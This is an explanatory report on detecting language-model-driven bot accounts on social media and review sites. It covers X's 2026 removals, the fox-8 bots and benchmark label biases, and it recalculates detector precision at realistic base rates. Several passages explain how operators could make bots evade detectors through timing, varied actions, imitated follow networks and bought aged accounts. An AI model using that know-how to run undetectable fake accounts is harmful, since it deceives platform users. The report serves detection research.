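Platforms have more data than these researchers but reveal less about how they use it. The News International's *X removes 42,000 AI chatbot accounts, wins praise from users* (2026) describes a purge X announced in July 2026. Nikita Bier, then X's head of product, objected to software that replies to people "without a human in the loop". His statement gave the reason for the removals but not the method, the error rate or the number of chatbots that remained.

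X did post public updates on the campaign for 24 hours, showing how the spam evolved and how the company countered it, according to Montti (2026), in *X Live-Tweets Its Fight Against Chatbot Spam In Real-Time*. Hutchinson (2026), in *X updates its engagement bait detection*, reports that X was also using its language model Grok that month to exclude accounts that beg for engagement from creator payments. That was a separate campaign, so it doesn't show that Grok found the chatbots.

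Bier's rule covers automation, whether or not the account is fake. A real person who lets a program answer strangers all day would break it, but someone who asks a chatbot for a draft and posts it by hand would not. Both could publish identical replies, so X would need other evidence to tell them apart, such as how fast the replies were posted or whether any reading came first.

In August, X announced a larger find. TechRadar's *X says it found and took down a Chinese bot farm* reports that the farm had about 200,000 accounts, of which only about 200 posted against AI data centres. X presumably connected the rest through something other than that topic.

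### Can agents imitate behaviour too?

Better text does not by itself hide how a bot operator's accounts behave. *Large Language Models and Social Media Information Integrity* (2026) recommends that developers measure separately what a detector gains from three signals other than text: how varied an account's actions are, whether many accounts are active at the same time, and whether accounts form unusually dense groups.

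Timing is probably the easiest pattern to disguise. Cryan noted in 2017 that an operator can post automated reviews at any pace, avoiding the burst that a hired crowd tends to produce. In the Telegram experiment, spreading posts out was enough to defeat a detector based on timing. Neither shows that an agent can keep up a full human routine, with sleep, busy evenings and quiet weeks. But doing so only requires better software, as does hiding the cursor movements that still give browser agents away.

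The best evidence on the order of actions comes from the fox-8 bots. *Behavior Change as a Signal for Identifying Social Media Manipulation* splits each account's sequence of actions into short segments and measures how much each segment differs from earlier ones. People tend to change moderately, while bots in older collections often changed very little or drastically. The fox-8 bots changed their actions about as much as people did, so this signal alone would not have exposed them. They differed more from people in what they posted, switching more often between plain text, links, hashtags and other kinds of content.

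The bots were also too similar to one another. Yang and Menczer found that people varied widely in their mix of posts, replies and retweets, while the bots clustered around one mix. They suspect that a single program chose every bot's actions using the same probabilities. Each account could therefore look normal on its own even though the group did not.

The *Behavior Change* study compared several ways to find such groups, on fox-8 and on 32 influence campaigns that Twitter had identified.

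| Evidence | F1 on fox-8 | Average F1 on 32 campaigns |
|---|---|---|
| Retweets of the same posts | 0.99 | 0.53 |
| Activity at the same times | 0.99 | 0.76 |
| Use of the same hashtags | 0.34 | 0.56 |
| Changes in each account's behaviour | 0.94 | 0.88 |

The near-perfect scores on fox-8 greatly overstate how well coordination reveals language-model bots, because the tweets from the human accounts used for comparison date from years earlier. Those people could hardly have retweeted the same new posts as the bots or been active at the same times. Both scores fell sharply on the influence campaigns, where the ordinary accounts came from the same periods. The method based on changes in behaviour did better, but it learned from labelled accounts in the same campaign, which a platform would not have when a new campaign begins.

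Social ties ought to be harder to imitate, and early language-model bots imitated them poorly. In *Beyond Individual Mimicry*, Bu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) report that in earlier simulations most bots had few or no links, and chains of follows connected fewer than 2 per cent of pairs. They trained a small language model on real users' connections and had it build a network of 1,000 simulated bots. The average distance between two bots was 4.77 steps, compared with 4.7 for people in a study of Facebook. They then mixed the bots with 1,000 real users and tested three detectors that analyse networks.

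| What the simulated bots imitated | Accuracy of the three detectors |
|---|---|
| Neither part of human social ties | 86–88% |
| Who follows whom | 79–81% |
| Who follows whom, and how people treat close and distant contacts | 71–74% |

The detectors still did better than the 50 per cent expected from guessing, but they made about twice as many mistakes. They had been trained on a different collection of accounts, and retraining them on bots like these might recover some of the loss. The simulation also left out the hardest part of the bots' task, persuading strangers to follow back, because the bots followed one another.

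### What imitation costs

An operator can make a bot's wording and timing look human without anyone's help, but imitating other signals takes money, years of waiting or someone else's consent.

| What the operator needs | Main cost |
|---|---|
| Human-like wording | Almost nothing |
| Irregular gaps and varied actions | Little, although slow posting makes a deadline harder to meet |
| Human-like ties among the bots | Some computing and a large group of accounts |
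| Separate devices and network addresses | Money for each one |
| A long account history | Years of waiting, or the price of an old account |
| Friends and followers outside the group | Other people's consent |
| A verified purchase | The price of the product, unless the seller refunds it |

An operator can buy old accounts instead of waiting for new ones to age, but a bought account comes with a record of its former owner's habits. Katyal gives the example of an account that spends six years on a quiet hobby and then six weeks on coordinated political messages. The sudden change would look suspicious despite the account's reassuring age and follower count. A careful buyer could make the change gradually, but the account would then take longer to become useful.

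The work and expense also grow with the number of accounts. Giving one bot a believable routine is easy, but if 300 bots share it, the similarity can expose them. Each needs its own habits, and preferably its own device and address. Even then, they all have to rate the products of whoever is paying.

Bots don't need other people's consent to post on review sites, and Meng and colleagues argue that these sites need trustworthy checks that the reviewer bought the product. Such a check would stop a bot from reviewing many products without buying them, though it would do less against sellers who refund reviewers' purchases.

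Operators can also hire people instead of imitating them, as the Singapore provider did. That gives them real accounts with real habits, but they have to pay for every post.

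## How detectors are tested, and why reported accuracy can mislead

Many published bot detectors are right more than 95 per cent of the time in tests. They can do much worse on a live platform, because their test scores depend on who labelled the accounts, where those accounts came from and how many of them were bots.

### Where labels come from

Researchers usually cannot be certain whether an account is a bot, so they rely on substitutes, each with its own bias.

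| Source of labels | Main bias |
|---|---|
| Human judgement | People miss convincing bots and suspect unusual users |
| Platform suspensions | Bots that the platform missed count as human |
| Yelp's filter | The labels record what Yelp's software decided, right or wrong |
| Purchased reviews or followers | They come only from sellers whom researchers can find |
| Confessed bots | Bots that hide are harder to recognise |

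Suppose a collection contains 100 bots and the platform has suspended 60 of them. Researchers who label suspended accounts as bots and all others as human will train a model to copy the platform's mistakes, such as missing the other 40 bots. If they use the same labels for testing, a detector that flags exactly the 100 bots will get a precision of only 60 per cent, while one that flags just the 60 will get a perfect score. Safarpoor Dehkordi and Zehmakan criticise an earlier study for using deleted accounts in this way, because sophisticated fake accounts can survive for a long time and real people close accounts for many reasons.

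Yelp's filter causes the same problem for reviews. A model that scores well on the Yelp collection has learned to predict the filter's decisions, and outsiders can't tell how often those decisions are right.

Researchers who buy followers, or who watch sellers order reviews, at least know that the activity was for sale. But one seller's accounts may look very different from another's. *Simplistic Collection and Labeling Practices Limit the Utility of Benchmark Datasets* (Hays, Schutzman and colleagues, 2023) examines two collections of fake Twitter followers that researchers had bought. One yes/no question about an account was enough to identify its collection with 97 per cent accuracy. A purchase also doesn't show whether software or a person runs the account.

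The most reliable labels come from accounts that disclose they are bots, such as some that post computer-generated art. These bots have no reason to imitate people, so detecting them is little evidence that a detector can find deceptive ones. The fox-8 bots were exposed when they accidentally posted ChatGPT's refusals, so that collection would not include bots from a more careful operator.

### When annotators disagree

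To label the bots for the digital DNA study, which compared accounts' actions as strings of letters, Cresci and colleagues asked two postgraduate students to judge each suspected account. A doctoral student settled disagreements. The researchers measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which allows for the fact that two people will sometimes agree by luck:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

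Two people who each label half of the accounts as bots would agree on about 50 per cent of them by chance. If they actually agree on 90 per cent, kappa is (0.9 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = 0.8. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

Kappa was 0.82 for the accounts that retweeted the candidate in Rome but only 0.35 for those that advertised Amazon products. Much of this difference probably comes from the mix of accounts, since about half of the Rome accounts were bots, compared with 89 per cent of the Amazon ones. If each student labelled roughly those shares as bots, chance agreement would be 50 per cent for Rome and 81 per cent for Amazon, and the two kappas would correspond to actual agreement on about 91 and 88 per cent of accounts.

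The Amazon labels are even less reliable. On the same assumption, the students disagreed about roughly 65 of the 520 accounts, while only 56 were finally labelled human. The doctoral student may therefore have decided many of the cases that mattered. Even high agreement would not prove the labels right, since a convincing bot can fool both annotators.

Some disagreements about which accounts are bots come from differing definitions. *Demystifying Misconceptions in Social Bots Research* (Cresci, Yang and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of an account that software runs most of the time but whose owner sometimes replies personally. One researcher may label it human because it can hold a conversation, while another counts any account that uses automation as a bot. A detector built on the second definition will seem to raise false alarms in a test that uses the first.

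### Simple rules that score well

The people in the digital DNA study were 3,474 Twitter users who had answered a question from the researchers. Hays and colleagues found that these users had all tweeted the word "earthquake". The accounts came from an earlier project on detecting natural disasters, in which an automated account replied to such tweets to ask for details.

These users also make up the human half of cresci-2017, one of the most popular collections for testing bot detectors. In that collection, a rule that checks only whether an account has tweeted the word "earthquake" is right about 98 per cent of the time. Digital DNA ignores words, so this difference couldn't have raised its accuracy, but it could raise the accuracy of a neural network that uses the text of tweets.

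Hays and colleagues looked for similar rules in other collections, allowing up to four yes/no questions per account. They then trained a larger model on all but one of the collections and tested it on the remaining one. The last column below gives its balanced accuracy, the average of the share of bots and the share of people it classified correctly. Random guessing would score 50 per cent.

| Collection | Questions needed | Accuracy of simple rule | Best published accuracy | Balanced accuracy after training on the others |
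|---|---|---|---|---|
| cresci-2017 | 1 | 98% | 100% | 84% |
| caverlee-2011 | 2 | 91% | 99% | 57% |
| TwiBot-20 | 1 | 82% | 87% | 55% |
| gilani-2017 | 3 | 77% | 86% | 52% |
| rtbust-2019 | 4 | 71% | 93% | 53% |

Detection rules often reflect how researchers gathered the accounts. In caverlee-2011, an account's creation date is a strong clue, probably because the researchers attracted spammers with decoy accounts over a few months and most of the spammers were new. Models transferred well to cresci-2017, but that dataset shares some accounts and collection methods with the other datasets.

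The models' poor results on other collections are good evidence that bots differ between collections. They are weaker evidence about behavioural signals, because the transferred models used only totals, such as the number of followers and tweets. Timing may not transfer any better. The best detector in rtbust-2019 used the gaps between retweets, but the people who labelled the accounts had also looked for suspicious retweet timing, so the detector's 93 per cent score may partly measure agreement with the labellers' method.

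Cresci, Yang and colleagues, who include two of Botometer's developers, reply that the comparison is unfair because a rule fitted to one collection will naturally compete well there with a detector designed for many kinds of bot. They also object that Hays and colleagues tested only supervised detectors but drew conclusions about the whole field. They add that every collection will be biased, because bots with the same operator resemble one another and nobody can take a random sample of bots that are hiding.

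These objections count against the idea that no detector works, but they don't show that the high scores are reliable. If every collection is biased, a detector's success on one is weak evidence that it will catch bots from elsewhere. Both sides agree that bot detection is far from solved.

### TwiBot-20 and TwiBot-22

Two larger Twitter collections are now commonly used to test detectors. One of them, TwiBot-20, has 229,580 accounts, but only 11,826 are labelled, 6,589 of them as bots. Crowdworkers labelled most of these, but every account with a verified badge automatically counted as human, which is why a rule that checks only for the badge is right 82 per cent of the time.

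Feng, Tan and colleagues (2022), in *TwiBot-22*, built a collection of a million accounts with 88 million tweets. They began with the account of an AI conference and followed its connections outwards, deliberately choosing varied accounts. They labelled 139,943 of them as bots, in four steps:

1. Researchers from their own group judged 1,000 random accounts, with five people assigned to each.
2. Eight hand-written rules and seven classifiers labelled the other accounts, and the team discarded each classifier's least certain 40 per cent.
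3. A program combined these verdicts, giving more weight to the more reliable ones.
4. A final neural network learned from the combined verdicts and labelled everyone.

The final labels matched the researchers' judgements on 90.5 per cent of the accounts kept back for checking. If the researchers were right, nearly one label in ten is wrong, and even a perfect detector would score only about 90 per cent against these labels.

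Feng and colleagues compared 35 detectors. Graph neural networks performed best, but some of the same types of network had also helped produce the TwiBot-22 labels.

| Network | Type helped label TwiBot-22? | Accuracy on TwiBot-20 | Accuracy on TwiBot-22 |
|---|---|---|---|
| BotRGCN | Yes | 85.8% | 79.7% |
| GAT | Yes | 83.3% | 79.5% |
| GCN | Yes | 77.5% | 78.4% |
| SimpleHGN | No | 86.7% | 76.7% |
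| RGT | No | 86.6% | 76.5% |
| HGT | No | 86.9% | 74.9% |

Of these six network types, the three that helped label TwiBot-22 scored highest on it but lowest on TwiBot-20. This may be a coincidence, but it would be expected if the labels reflected some of those networks' tendencies. Katyal notes that a newer system, BotBR, was reported in 2025 to have achieved the best results yet on TwiBot-22. A higher score on that dataset could also mean closer agreement with the programs that labelled it.

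The comparison included a new implementation of digital DNA, which was right only 33.5 per cent of the time on cresci-2017 and 47.8 per cent on TwiBot-20. The original study reported about 97 per cent on some of the same bots and people. The new implementation may have been poor, or the cut-off that separated one family of bots from people may have failed when several families were mixed. Either way, the original figure is not a reliable guide to the accuracy others would get.

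### The argument over Botometer

Botometer gives each Twitter account a score from 0 to 1, and social scientists have often counted every account above a chosen threshold as a bot. Rauchfleisch and Kaiser (2020), in *The False positive problem of automatic bot detection in social science research*, tested this practice by collecting scores for 4,134 accounts over three months in 2019. Many of the accounts should have been easy to classify, since they belonged to American and German politicians or were openly labelled as bots.

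Botometer separated the American politicians from the bots well, with an AUC of 0.93, but its AUC for the German politicians was only 0.77. The researchers then adjusted the sample so that 15 per cent of accounts were bots, and used a threshold of 0.76 from an earlier study. Across all the accounts, precision was 59 per cent and recall about 20 per cent. Those figures imply a false-positive rate of only about 2.5 per cent, yet two in five flagged accounts were human. With the German politicians and the mostly English-language bots, precision fell to 24 per cent.

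The detector's classification of an account could also change from one day to another. Over the three months, 27 per cent of the newly collected bots had scores both above and below the threshold.

Botometer's developers replied that some of the German politicians might partly automate their accounts. Rauchfleisch and Kaiser checked the 27 politicians with scores above the threshold and found only one such case, a politician whose Facebook posts also went to Twitter automatically. Most of the others had hardly tweeted, so automation doesn't explain the errors.

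The developers also released a new version. *Detection of Novel Social Bots by Ensembles of Specialized Classifiers* (2020) describes how it runs a separate classifier for each type of bot and uses the highest score. This raised F1 on unfamiliar accounts by an average of 56 per cent, and AUC was 0.99 on held-back parts of the new version's own training data. Rauchfleisch and Kaiser accept that the new version is better, but say that it still lacks adequate training data in other languages. When Feng and colleagues tested Botometer on nine collections, its accuracy ranged from 94.2 per cent on cresci-2017 to 49.9 per cent on TwiBot-22.

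One study used Botometer to estimate that 9.9 per cent of German parties' Twitter followers were bots in 2017. Using the same threshold in 2019, Gallwitz and Kreil got 51.8 per cent (*Investigating the Validity of Botometer-based Social Bot Studies*, 2022). They closely examined 109 of the flagged accounts and found no "social bots", by which they meant automated accounts that pose as people to manipulate opinion.

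Cresci, Yang and colleagues object that Gallwitz and Kreil labelled accounts inconsistently, for instance by counting as human some accounts that automatically post news headlines. A broader definition of "bot" would have included some of the flagged accounts, but it would not explain why many others were flagged despite showing no automation.

Gallwitz and Kreil's other argument is harder to answer. Researchers find more bots when they lower the threshold, so the number of flagged accounts cannot show how common bots are unless someone checks those accounts. Gallwitz and Kreil trace even the 15 per cent that Rauchfleisch and Kaiser used to an earlier version of Botometer, whose results nobody had verified by hand.

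Botometer's developers now give similar advice. *Social Bots* (2023), their practical guide, recommends labelling a batch of accounts from the setting under study and training a classifier on them, although it notes that this is often impractical.

### Recalculating for a realistic share of bots

Katyal's random forest, a classifier that combines many decision trees, used only account-history signals. It had a precision of 93 per cent and a recall of 89 per cent on a collection in which 43 per cent of accounts were bots. For every 1,000 accounts, it therefore caught about 383 of the 430 bots and wrongly flagged about 29 of the 570 people, a false-positive rate of about 5 per cent.

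If only 1 per cent of 100,000 accounts were bots, the classifier would catch 891 of the 1,000 bots but also flag about 5,000 of the 99,000 people. Only 15 per cent of its flags would be correct.

| Share of accounts that are bots | Precision |
|---|---|
| 43% | 93% |
| 10% | 66% |
| 1% | 15% |
| 0.1% | 2% |

These figures are rough. In a separate test, Katyal's classifier wrongly flagged 14 of 416 people, or 3.4 per cent. With that false-positive rate, precision at a 1 per cent base rate would rise to about 21 per cent. But the false-positive rate could be higher among users less prominent than those in Katyal's data.

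With the same recall and a 1 per cent base rate, 90 per cent precision requires a false-positive rate of about 0.1 per cent. Katyal's test was far too small to measure a rate that low. A detector that makes no mistakes on 416 people could easily have a true false-positive rate of 0.5 per cent. To show with 95 per cent confidence that the rate is below 0.1 per cent, a detector would have to check about 3,000 genuine accounts and flag none of them. A detector with a rate of exactly 0.1 per cent would have about a 5 per cent chance of doing that (0.999³⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05).

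### What a sound test needs

Cresci, Yang and colleagues recommend recent data, tests on unfamiliar bots and manual checks of the results. Together with the base-rate problem, their advice suggests a test with the following features:

- **Later data.** Researchers train the detector on accounts from before a certain date and test it on later ones. It should use only what the platform would have known when it had to decide, so a test of a new review can't use the reviewer's next ten.
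- **Unseen bot families.** All the accounts from one operator go either into training or into the test. If researchers split them at random, the detector can recognise the test bots by their resemblance to the training bots.
- **A realistic base rate.** The test includes many more people than bots, and the people come from the same period and part of the site.
- **Live measurement.** Reviewers check a random sample of what the detector flags on the real platform, without seeing its scores, and a random sample of what it passes.

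The sample of unflagged accounts is easy to neglect, but without it a platform cannot estimate how many bots its detector misses. Suppose a detector flags 1,000 of a million accounts, and manual checks of 200 flagged accounts find 180 bots. Precision is 90 per cent, so the detector has caught about 900 bots. If checks of a random 2,000 unflagged accounts find another 10 bots, the detector has missed about 5,000, and its recall is only about 15 per cent.

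Even careful measurement on a live platform depends on whether the people checking the results can recognise a bot. The platform can help by showing them evidence that the detector didn't use, such as login records.

### What outsiders can check

Outsiders can rarely run such a test. They can track deleted reviews, as Reviewflowz did, or ask researchers for lists of the accounts that a study counted as bots. But researchers gave Gallwitz and Kreil such a list for only one peer-reviewed study that used Botometer.

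Older results are also hard to repeat. Hays and colleagues left out two datasets because only the accounts' ID numbers were available and too much time had passed to collect the rest of the data. Katyal could not compare the random forest with Botometer because Botometer needs live Twitter data, which was no longer available for those accounts.

The European Union's Digital Services Act gives researchers a legal right to some of the missing data. This right applies to platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, including Facebook, X and Amazon's shop, so smaller review sites may fall outside it. Eligible researchers can ask for public data, such as posts and reviews. Since 29 October 2025, they can also apply to a national regulator for internal data. They must belong to a research organisation, be independent of commercial interests, protect the data and study risks that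 the law covers.

In 2026, this second route is the most promising way for outsiders to test behavioural detectors, because it could give them the exact times and order of actions that public pages leave out. However, a platform can ask the regulator to change a request that would expose trade secrets or weaken its security, and it may well argue that sharing its detection signals would do so. Public data has caused disputes too, and in December 2025 the European Commission fined X €120 million, partly for obstructing researchers' access to it.

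Researchers who do get internal records will still have to label a sample of accounts themselves instead of relying on the platform's own verdicts.
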